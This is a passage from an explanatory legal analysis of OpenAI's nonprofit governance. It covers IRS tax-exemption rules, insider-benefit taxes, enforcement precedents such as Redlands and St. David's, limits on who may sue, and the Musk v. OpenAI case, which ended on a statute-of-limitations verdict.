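In its 2022 return, OpenAI listed the steps it had taken to protect its tax exemption. It had kept control of the partnership, required the partnership agreement to put exempt purposes ahead of maximising profits, and required the partnership's contracts with the nonprofit to be at least as favourable to the nonprofit as deals between unrelated parties. The exemption thus supported a promise that the IRS could not have enforced directly.

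That support has probably been weaker since the 2025 restructuring. The main business is now a corporation, and tax law does not ordinarily treat a corporation's activities as those of its shareholders. The nonprofit could own shares in a company that put profit first, much as a university can own shares in an oil company. The agreements with the attorneys general now do more than tax law to hold the company to the mission.

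Losing its tax exemption would cost the nonprofit far more now than before the restructuring. In 2024 it had $686,838 in investment income, on which the 21% federal corporate tax would have been at most about $144,000. Donors would have lost their tax deductions, but they gave only $4,433 that year. Since the restructuring, the nonprofit has held shares worth about $130 billion. If it sold $1 billion of them as a taxable corporation, and nearly all of the price was profit, it would owe roughly $210 million.

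### Private benefit and insider gain

A charity must serve the public rather than private interests. It may benefit private people incidentally, as when a hospital helps the pharmacy next door. The rule is stricter for insiders such as directors and founders, who may not take any share of the charity's earnings. They can still receive reasonable pay and do business with the charity on fair terms. OpenAI's application disclosed a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, and such a loan is lawful if its terms do not unfairly favor the lender.

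Section 4958 of the tax code lets the IRS punish improper gains without revoking a charity's tax exemption. It taxes people with substantial influence over a public charity, and their relatives, if they receive more from the charity than they give in return.

Suppose a charity pays its chief executive $900,000 for work worth $600,000. The excess benefit is $300,000.

- The executive owes a tax of 25%, or $75,000.
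- The executive must also repay the $300,000 to the charity, with interest.
- An executive who does not repay in time owes a further 200%, or $600,000.
- Directors who knowingly approved the payment owe 10% between them. That would be $30,000, but the law caps it at $20,000.

An executive who refused to repay an excess of $300,000 could therefore owe $675,000 in tax. These taxes go to the government, while the repayment goes to the charity.

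The law also covers benefits that insiders receive through a business the charity controls. This matters at OpenAI because its companies pay most of the people who run the nonprofit. The nonprofit's outside directors received no pay in 2023, according to OpenAI's return for that year. In 2024 four of them received at least $140,000 each, all of it paid by related organisations. Such fees are lawful if they are reasonable, and OpenAI reported no excess benefits in either year. But they mean the business was paying directors who were supposed to supervise it for the public.

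Section 4958 would not apply to most decisions about safety. Suppose an executive who owns shares persuades the board to release a model too early, and the share price doubles. If the shares were reasonable pay when the executive received them, the gain is not an excess benefit, even if the release was reckless.

### Penalties for false or incomplete forms

The table gives the amounts in the statutes. The IRS adjusts some of them for inflation.

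| Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Late, incomplete or incorrect Form 990 | $20 a day, up to $10,000, for a charity with receipts of $1 million or less; $100 a day, up to $50,000, for a larger one |
| No return for three years in a row | Automatic loss of the exemption |
| Refusing to let the public see a return | $20 a day, up to $10,000 |
| Wilfully signing a return that the signer does not believe is true on a material point | Up to three years in prison, and a fine |

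OpenAI's nonprofit would have paid the lower rate for 2024. Its receipts were only $691,271, because the form does not count the revenue of the business the nonprofit controls.

Prosecutors would find it very hard to use this serious criminal penalty against a mission statement, because they would have to prove that the person who signed the return did not believe the statement and that it was material. On 13 November 2024, Altman signed the 2023 return, which described a mission "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI had just taken $6.6 billion in funding that depended on its restructuring, so a critic might call the statement false. But a mission describes what an organisation is trying to do, and Altman could reply that OpenAI needed the money to pursue it.

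A false statement of fact on the return, such as a wrong figure for an insider's pay, would make an easier case if it were a lie, but an error is not enough. On its 2024 return, OpenAI answered yes to a question about whether it followed a written policy for evaluating joint ventures, then explained in an attached schedule that it had no written joint venture policy for its for-profit subsidiaries. These answers are hard to reconcile, but someone trying to deceive the IRS would probably not have included the explanation.

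Members of the public can report a charity to the IRS, but they generally cannot sue to make the IRS investigate or revoke the charity's tax exemption. Confidentiality rules also usually prevent the IRS from telling them what it did with a complaint.

### How other people can use the forms

The forms can serve as evidence for someone who has a separate legal right to enforce. In a dispute over the old open-source clause, for example, an attorney general could cite the early returns, in which OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share" its plans and capabilities, to show that it understood the commitment broadly. Courts can generally consider an organisation's own past statements as evidence against it.

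State officials can get this evidence without waiting for the IRS to send it. California told OpenAI to attach its Form 1023 and the IRS's exemption letter to its registration form, so the attorney general could have compared the original plans with the mission statement in each annual return.

Donors can use the forms to check whether a charity still has the aims they wanted to support. But a public return may count against them, because it can help show that they should have known about a change and sued sooner.

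The returns matter more now that OpenAI offers less access to its other documents. In 2022 it wrote that its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements were available on request, but in its 2024 return it wrote that it made none of them available "except as required by law".

Willison points out that Anthropic, which was never a charity, has no comparable yearly record. Before it went public, outsiders had to trace changes in its mission through certificates from Delaware.

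## When the IRS has enforced a charity's stated purpose and when it has not

The IRS has refused or revoked tax exemptions when charities handed control to profit-seeking partners, and in the 2000s it acted against much of the credit-counselling industry. No charity in the best-known cases lost its exemption for dropping a promise of openness or safety.

### Charities that gave up control to business partners

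In the 1990s, many nonprofit hospitals needed money and formed joint ventures with for-profit chains. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) explained when a charity could join such a venture and keep its tax exemption. A revenue ruling is the IRS's published view of how tax law applies to a set of facts. Courts give it weight but do not have to follow it.

The ruling compares two imaginary charities. Each puts its hospital and all its other operating assets into a company it owns jointly with a for-profit chain.

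| | Charity that stays exempt | Charity that loses its exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the joint company's board | Three of five | Three of six |
| Duty to the community | Overrides profit | None in the governing documents |
| Daily management | An unrelated firm | A subsidiary of the chain |
| Renewing the manager's contract | Both sides must agree | The manager alone decides |

The IRS treats the joint company's activities as the charity's own, so the charity must show that they serve the public and benefit its partner only incidentally. A charity can show this if it has a majority on the board and a binding duty to the community, but not if it shares control with a profit-seeking partner under documents that never mention charity.

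The following year, the U.S. Tax Court applied similar reasoning to a real case, *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. A California nonprofit's only activity was its share in a surgery centre. The nonprofit and a for-profit company each chose two of the four managing directors. An affiliate of the company ran the centre for 6% of gross revenue under a 15-year contract, which the affiliate could extend by ten years without anyone's consent.

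The nonprofit argued that the centre's work mattered, not who controlled it, but the judge disagreed. The nonprofit had blocked several proposals to expand the centre's services, but it could not start a new service or dismiss the manager without a vote from the other side. It also had a good financial deal, since its parent had put in about 37% of the partners' capital for 46% of the profits, but even generous terms did not make up for the loss of control. The Ninth Circuit (2001), a federal appeals court, adopted the Tax Court's holding in a short opinion.

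The IRS did less well against St. David's, a hospital charity in Austin, Texas. In 1996 St. David's put all its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, a national chain. The IRS audited St. David's in 1998 and concluded that the charity no longer qualified for tax exemption. St. David's paid the tax under protest, sued for a refund and won in the trial court, which also ordered the government to pay $951,569.83 towards its legal costs.

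The government appealed, and in *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003) the Fifth Circuit cancelled both awards and sent the case back for trial. The judges agreed that the hospitals did important charitable work but doubted that St. David's controlled them. St. David's chose only half the board, and an HCA subsidiary could manage the hospitals until 2050. St. David's could ask to dissolve the partnership in some circumstances, but a non-compete clause would then have barred it for two years from competing in Austin, the only city it served.

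The partnership agreement required the manager to run the hospitals for the community's benefit. The judges accepted that this wording met the IRS's standard, but they doubted that St. David's would go to court each time the manager broke the rule. The agreement also required the chief executive to report every year on care for the poor. Apparently no report appeared until the IRS began its audit, and St. David's did not claim to have punished anyone for this. The missing reports gave the judges serious doubts about the charity's control.

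In March 2004 a jury nevertheless found that St. David's had kept enough control, and the government did not appeal. The chief executive of St. David's said it could have owed nearly $40 million if it had lost, according to HealthLawBlog's *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004). The facts resembled those in *Redlands*, so the different outcomes suggest that it is hard to predict how the test will apply in close cases.

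LexBlog describes a hospital that lost its exemption after leasing its operations to a for-profit company. The lease included a promise of charity care, but the hospital no longer had the power to run its own operations. The IRS also noted that the hospital operated very differently from what it had described in its application for exemption. This is about as close as the agency comes to enforcing such an application, and the departure from the application mattered because private parties had benefited from it.

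The rule is looser when the joint business is a small part of what a charity does. In a 2004 ruling (summarised by Mondaq), the IRS let a university keep its exemption even though it did not have majority control over every decision of a joint company. OpenAI could not have relied on that ruling in 2019, because it moved most of its work into the partnership.

### OpenAI under the same test

On paper, OpenAI's 2019 partnership protected its charitable purpose better than the hospital venture the IRS had approved, because the nonprofit controlled the whole board and the mission came before profit.

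However, a nonprofit can fail to qualify for tax exemption even when no company formally controls it. In *est of Hawaii*, a 1979 case that both the IRS and the Tax Court relied on, a nonprofit sold personal-development seminars under licence from several companies. The companies had no formal power over the nonprofit, but their contracts let them set its prices and supply its managers. The nonprofit was denied exemption, even though the amounts it paid the companies were reasonable.

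Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and computers, and its threats helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. An examiner could have asked whether Microsoft had effective control. OpenAI told California's attorney general that Microsoft did not, because it had never had a vote on the nonprofit's board, had given up a non-voting observer's seat in July 2024 after less than a year, and had negotiated at arm's length. Those are good answers, as Microsoft is not known to have set OpenAI's prices or chosen its managers. But the Fifth Circuit was also concerned about bargaining strength, since a charity that needs a deal to survive may compromise its mission. OpenAI described its need for capital in similar terms.

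By October 2024 some nonprofit tax experts thought OpenAI had reached or passed the limits of its structure, Fortune (2024) reported.

What the partnership sold may have been a bigger problem for OpenAI. A charity's control of a partnership protects its exemption only if the partnership's activity is charitable, and selling useful products is not enough to make it so. The IRS's hospital ruling gives the example of pharmacies, which do not qualify as charities just because the medicines they sell promote health. An IRS examiner could have applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI could have pointed to its free version, its safety research and the priority its documents gave to the mission. No court has decided the question.

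The 2025 restructuring made most of this argument irrelevant. The hospital ruling covers businesses taxed as partnerships, and OpenAI's main business is now a corporation, which tax law ordinarily treats as separate from its shareholders. If the ruling still applied, the new structure would do worse than the old one on one point, because the company's directors put the mission first only on safety and security.

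A charity in a partnership protects its tax exemption by keeping tight control, but a charity that controls a corporation has a reason to stay out of its daily business. The IRS normally treats the two as separate, but it may treat them as one if the charity runs that business so closely that the company is merely its instrument. A cautious tax lawyer might therefore advise OpenAI's nonprofit to supervise the company through its board and leave routine decisions alone. That advice could keep the nonprofit out of many safety decisions, such as whether to pause a test, because they are routine until something goes wrong.

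The restructuring may have benefited investors at the charity's expense if the nonprofit gave up more than it received. A July commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. Delaware's attorney general hired a financial adviser for her review, but that is not a published appraisal.

### The credit-counselling revocations

The strongest example of the IRS enforcing a purpose across a whole industry is credit counselling. Older agencies taught people to budget and helped them repay their debts, often free of charge. From the 1990s, newer agencies used the same tax exemption to sell debt-management plans by telephone. Many gave callers little advice, charged high fees and passed the money to for-profit companies that their founders owned.

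A Senate subcommittee held hearings on the industry in 2004. The IRS audited 63 agencies, which together took in more than half of the industry's revenue. In May 2006 it announced that the 41 audits it had finished had all ended in revocation, proposed revocation or some other loss of exemption.

The case was partly about mission, because the agencies had drifted from education to sales. But the IRS also had evidence of private gain from fees and contracts with insiders' companies. Customers had complained, and the Federal Trade Commission had already sued AmeriDebt, one of the largest agencies. An AI charity that stopped publishing its research would leave much less evidence of this kind.

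Congress then wrote specific rules for credit-counselling agencies into the tax code. Since 2006, an exempt agency has had to tailor its advice to each client, and it may not turn people away because they cannot pay. Representatives of the public must control its board, and no more than half its revenue can come from creditors' payments for debt-management plans. An examiner can use an agency's records to check whether it follows most of these rules. Congress has set no comparable rules for charities that develop AI, such as a minimum budget for safety research or a duty to publish test results.

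### United Cancer Council and the limits of the power

The IRS can lose even when a charity has made a very bad deal. The United Cancer Council, a small charity close to bankruptcy, hired the fundraising company Watson & Hughey in 1984. Over five years, the company mailed about 80 million letters and raised $28.8 million. Of that, $26.5 million went to expenses and $2.3 million went to the charity.

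The IRS revoked the council's exemption back to the start of the contract. It argued that the fundraiser had gained so much power over the charity that the fundraiser counted as an insider, and insiders may not share in a charity's earnings. The Tax Court agreed in 1997, but the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed the decision two years later.

Judge Richard Posner wrote that the fundraiser was an outside company and had negotiated with an independent board. The board had perhaps bargained badly, but it had not handed the charity's money to its own members or founders. Posner feared that if a bad bargain were treated the same way, the IRS could threaten any charity whose contract looked too one-sided. He sent the case back to the Tax Court to consider whether the contract had benefited the fundraiser too much, which is unlawful even when the beneficiary is an outsider.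 The parties settled before the court ruled on that question.

An AI charity that signed a lopsided contract with a computing supplier could use the same defence. The IRS would have to show that the supplier was an insider or received a substantial private benefit, not just that the charity got a poor deal or that its mission suffered.

### Mozilla, Yorba and the value of openness

Two cases about open-source software suggest that the IRS has little interest in enforcing openness. Google paid to be the default search engine in the Mozilla Foundation's open-source Firefox browser, and in 2008 the IRS began auditing the foundation over such income. The main dispute was whether the payments were royalties, which a charity can usually receive tax-free, or ordinary business income. The IRS never disputed whether Mozilla was open enough. Mozilla settled in 2012 for about $1.5 million and kept its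 exemption.

In 2005, Mozilla moved its browser business into a subsidiary that paid tax on its profits, so OpenAI's comparison of itself to Mozilla is fair as far as tax goes. But Firefox's code remained open after the move, while OpenAI's most important models did not.

In May 2014, the IRS refused tax exemption to the Yorba Foundation, a small San Francisco group that wrote free programs for the Linux operating system, including the photo manager Shotwell. Yorba had applied in December 2009. The agency objected that anyone could use the software for any purpose, including a commercial one. It did not accept that giving software to the general public was charitable in itself, or that Yorba's programming was scientific research in the public interest.

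The refusal is hard to reconcile with the exemption the IRS granted OpenAI in 2016, about two months after it applied, because OpenAI also planned open-source releases. The IRS does not normally publish its reasons for approving a charity. OpenAI had described a research programme, which may have helped its application, and the IRS had sped up its handling of applications since Yorba applied.

Critics of the IRS's refusal to exempt Yorba had a good argument, since a public library does not lose its exemption because businesses borrow its books. But the refusal shows that an open-source promise can carry little weight in tax law. A charity's decision to stop publishing code is a weak reason to revoke its exemption if publishing code does not qualify it for one.

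### Why outsiders cannot make the IRS act

A charity can challenge the IRS in court if the agency revokes or refuses its exemption, as the Redlands nonprofit did when the agency refused its application. An outsider who thinks a charity should lose its exemption has almost no chance of getting a court to hear the case.

In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), poor people whom hospitals had turned away challenged an IRS ruling that relaxed the requirement for tax-exempt hospitals to treat people who could not pay. The Supreme Court dismissed the case for lack of standing. The hospitals were not defendants, and the judges could only guess whether the ruling had caused them to refuse treatment. Even if the plaintiffs won, a hospital might give up its exemption rather than treat them.

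*Allen v. Wright* (1984) extended this reasoning. Parents of Black children sued the IRS for failing to deny tax exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race. They argued that the exemptions helped white families leave the public schools, making desegregation harder. The Court accepted that a segregated education was a serious injury, but considered its link to the IRS's conduct too weak to let the parents sue. It also refused to let citizens sue just because the government was not following the law.

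A group worried about AI safety would face the same obstacle if it sued the IRS for leaving OpenAI's exemption in place. It would have to show that the exemption caused a particular harm to its members and that revocation would probably end that harm. But OpenAI's company could release the same model whether or not its nonprofit parent paid tax.

Outsiders can still report a charity to the IRS. A separate programme pays informants 15% to 30% of what the agency collects in larger cases, generally those with more than $2 million in dispute. Federal law also bars employers from retaliating against employees who report tax violations. An informant can appeal an award decision to the Tax Court but cannot use the appeal to force an investigation.

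IRS whistleblower rewards depend on the tax collected, so they are poorly suited to cases of broken promises. An employee might receive a large award for proving that an executive had taken millions from a charity, but the IRS might have nothing to tax if the proof showed only that managers had ignored safety tests. Still, *IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny* (Cohn, 2026) reports that IRS officials were working to improve compliance among exempt groups with whistleblowers' help.

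### How often the IRS looks

The IRS examines few charities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS examined 0.71% of exempt organisations' returns in 2013, down from 0.81% in 2011. At the 2013 rate, a charity that filed every year could expect an examination about once in 140 years. Some charities face a higher risk than others, because the agency chooses many of the organisations it examines.

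Those figures are old, but the IRS as a whole has since shrunk by about a quarter, from roughly 102,000 employees to 77,000 in the first five months of 2025, as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce.

Counts of revocations can mislead readers about enforcement. In June 2011 the IRS announced that about 275,000 organisations had automatically lost their exemptions for failing to file returns for three years. Many had probably ceased to exist. Such totals do not include charities that file on time but ignore their missions.

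A small staff can still pursue a few chosen targets. In September 2026, a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) warned about a *New York Post* report that Treasury officials were planning possible revocations against left-leaning groups, including the Open Society Foundations. According to the report, officials wanted much of the work done before the November elections. *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (Marquez, 2026) advises charities on preparing for such scrutiny.

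The letter cites section 7217 of the tax code, which makes it a crime for senior executive officials to ask the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The rule protects charities from politically motivated audits, but it also bars those officials from requesting an audit of a developer such as OpenAI over AI safety concerns.

### No public sign of action against OpenAI

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the IRS had audited OpenAI's nonprofit, penalised it or moved to revoke its tax exemption. An audit could be under way without the public knowing, because audits are confidential, but the IRS publishes the names of charities whose exemptions it has finally revoked.

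Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, told Fortune (2024) that one possible reason for the silence is that a charity may pursue profit as long as its charitable goal takes precedence. OpenAI stated in its documents that its charitable goal did.

The groups that petitioned California's attorney general in 2025 argued that OpenAI had violated the terms of its federal exemption. OpenAI replied that the claim had no basis in fact or law. California can investigate the underlying conduct, but only the federal government can revoke the exemption. The attorney general's office has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, according to the 2026 commentary in *Fortune*.

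*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, says it is imperative that some government authority stay alert to whether OpenAI's nonprofit meets its state and federal duties.

### What revocation would do to a safety promise

Revoking the exemption would make OpenAI's nonprofit pay tax, but it would not change the nonprofit's certificate or its agreements with the attorneys general. The directors would still owe their duties under state law, and the company could develop and release models as before.

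The charity would bear the cost, and investors in the company would lose nothing directly. OpenAI's nonprofit had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If nearly all of that were untaxed gain on OpenAI shares, the nonprofit would owe about $35 billion in tax, at the 21% federal rate, if it sold them as a taxable corporation. That money could otherwise pay for safety research or medical grants.

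The public would also learn less, because a taxable corporation files a confidential tax return instead of the public Form 990. The special taxes on insiders who take too much from a charity would stop applying after a few years.

A milder step, reclassifying OpenAI's nonprofit from a public charity to a private foundation, could do more damage to OpenAI's safety arrangements. Private foundations face stricter rules, and generally cannot keep more than 20% of a company's voting stock, counting insiders' shares. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity. If it were reclassified, it might have to give up the special shares that let it choose the company's directors, and those shares are the basis of its power over safety.

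The best argument for the IRS's power is that it works mainly through the advice lawyers give before anyone breaks a rule. After *Redlands*, Woods (1999) told all exempt organisations to re-examine their partnerships with for-profit companies. Berger reports in *Rev. Rul. 98-15's impact* that Columbia/HCA and a Virginia health foundation dissolved a joint venture principally because the IRS would not approve it. The two had agreed in advance to separate if they could not get the agency's approval, and no audit prompted the split.

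The threat of losing its tax exemption can also change who runs a charity. In 1999 the IRS told the Bishop Estate, a very rich Hawaiian trust that supports schools, that it would lose its exemption unless its five trustees left. A state court soon removed four and accepted the fifth's resignation. The estate kept its exemption under new leadership, which was much better for its pupils than if it had been taxed.

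OpenAI's 2019 partnership is probably one of these successes, since OpenAI designed some of the partnership's terms to protect its tax exemption, without any known threat from the IRS. But its lawyers had clear rulings on control to follow, while no ruling specifies how much safety testing an exempt AI developer must do.

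## Private lawsuits and time limits: Musk v. OpenAI

Private people can sometimes enforce a charity's purpose when officials do not, but few qualify, and they have less time to sue than officials do. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, persuaded a federal judge that a donor could sue. He lost on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the case ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

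### Who may sue besides the attorney general

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, which means using charitable assets for something other than their purpose:

- the charity itself, or a member suing in its name;
- an officer or a director;
- a person with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a right to get them back;
- the attorney general, or a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue, called a relator.

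At OpenAI, the same few people filled most of these categories. Its bylaws made the directors its only members, and the people Musk accused, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, were two of its most senior officers. A dissenting director could have sued, as the minority trustees did in *Holt*, but would have had to act quickly. California's supreme court ruled in 2023, in *Turner v. Victoria*, that directors can continue such a suit after losing their seats only if they filed it before leaving. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats that year, days after they voted to dismiss Altman.

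A relator needs the attorney general's permission to sue, which depends on whether the suit would serve the public. The relator normally pays for the case, while the attorney general keeps control and can end it. Relator suits help an attorney general's office that lacks staff, but they don't help a critic who thinks the office is wrong.

California courts also let people sue if they have a "special interest" in a charitable trust. In *Holt*, Justice Traynor remarked that donors who direct their gifts to particular charitable uses have such an interest, although no donor was suing in that case. An appeals court went further in 2005 and let a donor sue, in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery on the condition that it support basic research. If the University of California, Los Angeles, did not meet the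 conditions, the money would go to another medical school. The donor claimed that the university had not appointed a qualified person.

A donor's right to sue therefore depends heavily on the terms of the gift. A gift to a hospital for its general purposes creates no separate trust, but a gift to one "to support medical research" does. A donor who gives an AI charity $10 million to publish safety tests would likewise have a much better claim than one who lets it spend the money as it likes.

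### What Musk gave and on what terms

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million from 2016 to September 2020, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers on 15 January 2026. The judge treated that figure as undisputed after both sides had exchanged evidence, so it is more reliable than the $44 million that some accounts give and that Musk's side used in 2024. The $38 million included $12.7 million for rent on OpenAI's offices. Most of the rest came in quarterly payments of $5 million, which Musk stopped in 2017.

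Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. His evidence was mainly messages between the founders. In September 2017 he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they became a for-profit company three months later, he added, "then it was a lie". These notes were Musk's best evidence that the founders had misled him, but Brockman wrote them after Musk had given most of the money. Musk left the board in February 2018 and gave just under $10 million after that, all of it for rent.

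### How the case reached trial

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, and asked the judge to block OpenAI's planned restructuring until the case ended.

Gonzalez Rogers refused a preliminary injunction in March 2025 because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. But she offered an early trial, and Fortune (2025) reported that she cited the public interest and the harm that an unlawful conversion could do. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff accepted, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Commentators quoted in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* thought the ruling showed that the judge was sympathetic to Musk's main claim. It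 showed that she took the claim seriously, but she had not found that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

Neither attorney general took Musk's side. California's attorney general declined to join the suit in April 2025, and both offices negotiated directly with OpenAI until they reached agreements with the company in October.

That same month, OpenAI (2025) asked Gonzalez Rogers to rule for it without a trial. It argued that Musk had no standing, that his gifts had not created a charitable trust and that his fraud claims were too late. She rejected all three arguments in January 2026.

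On standing, she relied on the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow. Under the second edition, from 1959, the person who creates a charitable trust cannot sue to enforce it, but the third edition allows such suits. She used the third edition because California courts have turned to it for guidance.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up his rights by donating through intermediaries. He had used the charity YC.org and later donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let a donor take a tax deduction immediately and recommend later where the money should go. The charity owns the money and may ignore the recommendation. Gonzalez Rogers decided that Musk could still sue because the funds had sent the money to OpenAI as he advised. Ruling otherwise, she wrote, would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

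The ruling also helps the critics who want California law to govern OpenAI's charitable assets. Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that section 5142 did not apply to a Delaware corporation. She relied on *Lidow*, as the critics had, and on OpenAI's ties to California. Other judges do not have to follow this trial court ruling, but it gives donors to California-based charities a useful argument.

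She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. Two days before the trial opened, Musk dropped his fraud claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left three claims, each with its own cut-off date. The table uses dates that The American Bazaar reported.

| Claim | Against | Time limit | Too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before |
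|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs elsewhere) | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Helping with the breach | Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

Microsoft's date is later than the other three-year cut-off because Musk added the company to the case three months after he filed it.

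### Three weeks of evidence and a verdict on timing

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 with a nine-person advisory jury, which advises the judge but does not decide the case. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had moved the nonprofit's staff and technology into a business and become rich from it. Brockman's stake alone was worth about $30 billion. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos.

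OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported creating a for-profit business, as long as he controlled it. They said his gifts came with no conditions and that OpenAI had spent the money years earlier. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was now worth about $200 billion (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, 2026).

Musk wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit business, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Shortly before the trial, he had asked for any damages to go to the nonprofit rather than to him. His expert witness, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's gifts, more than 3,500 times what he gave.

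Gonzalez Rogers kept AI safety almost entirely out of the trial. She repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about it at length and did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said the case was about a charity's assets, and that a trial about AI harming humanity might come some other day. Even a complete victory for Musk would therefore not have settled whether OpenAI had been careful enough with its models.

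The jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims too late. Jurors did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, which asked about timing, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge adopted the finding as the court's own, AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She dismissed the claims in court that day and said a short written ruling would follow.

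Both sides exaggerated when they described the verdict. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called it "substantive" and said jurors had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts". But The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors had answered only the questions about time limits. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke it. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", but the jury could reach it only by rejecting his account of when he learned what OpenAI was doing.

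### When Musk's three years began

The three-year period starts when a person discovers the wrong, or has enough information that a reasonable person would have discovered it. Musk said he understood what had happened only in late 2022 or 2023, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. OpenAI pointed to much earlier events.

| What happened | Date | Last day to sue if the three years began then |
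|---|---|---|
| Altman sent Musk proposed terms for the for-profit partnership | 31 August 2018 | 31 August 2021 |
| OpenAI announced the partnership | 11 March 2019 | 11 March 2022 |
| The nonprofit removed open source from its purpose clause | 23 April 2020 | 23 April 2023 |
| Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" | September 2020 | September 2023 |
| Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion | January 2023 | January 2026 |

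Musk filed his August 2024 suit in time only if the three-year limit began with the last of these events. The suit he filed in February 2024 and later withdrew would also have been too late if the limit had begun with any of the first four.

Musk had a reasonable argument that OpenAI's early announcements told him too little. OpenAI said in 2019 that it would cap investors' returns, but the total cap was above $250 billion, and the business had to make that much before the nonprofit got any of the profits above the cap. Altman told Musk that investors "should never expect a profit", but there was no evidence that he told him the size of the cap or told him that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the business.

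The 2023 deal let Microsoft receive up to $60 billion, with the limit rising by 20% a year from 2025. The Daily Journal reported Musk's argument that the deal completed the breach by removing the caps on profit. The deal did keep a cap, but after ten increases it would have passed $370 billion. Musk could fairly say that a cap of that size no longer did much to protect the charity.

Musk's own statements about openness were much harder to explain. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, he wrote publicly that this "does seem like the opposite of open". He said openness was one of the two conditions he had attached to his gifts, so he had good reason to suspect a breach eleven months before the cut-off. He also testified that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled".

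In January, Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss the case on timing because she had to read the evidence in Musk's favour at that stage. The jurors could weigh it as they saw fit. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) repeated a report that they had found Musk was aware of the restructuring plans "as early as 2021". But they only had to decide whether he knew or should have known enough before each cut-off, and did not need to choose a year.

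### Why a slow, open change is hard to challenge

If a charity changes gradually and announces each step, a donor's time to sue can run out before the effects are obvious. Suppose a donor gives an AI charity $1 million on the condition that it publish its models. In the first year, the charity withholds one model as too dangerous. In the second, it creates a for-profit subsidiary and promises to stay in control. By the sixth, it publishes nothing and the subsidiary is worth billions. A suit in the first year would look petty and would probably fail. If the donor sued in the sixth year, the charity could argue that the suit was too late because the donor had known about the change for four years.

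A donor who sued OpenAI in 2019 would have faced a similar problem, because the nonprofit still controlled the business and OpenAI had announced that its mission came before investors' returns. Such announcements can reassure donors and also start the time limit for suing.

California law partly addresses this problem through a rule called continuous accrual, under which each new breach of a continuing duty can have its own time limit. A donor whose gift carried a clear condition might argue that the restructuring of 28 October 2025 was a new breach, which would give the donor until October 2028 to sue over it. That argument would not allow the donor to recover what the charity gave away in 2019.

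Donors can also protect themselves in advance. A gift agreement can require the charity to report each year on whether it is meeting the gift's condition, or can redirect the money if the charity stops meeting it. A donor who has doubts but does not want to sue can ask the charity to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit while they talk. If the charity refuses, the donor knows to see a lawyer.

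### The attorney general's ten years

Section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue after a claim arises. If the claims arose on the dates of the events, the state could sue over the 2019 transfer of OpenAI's staff and technology until March 2029, and over the removal of open source from its purpose clause until April 2030. Because Attorney General Rob Bonta reserved his rights in 2025, a successor could still examine the earlier changes.

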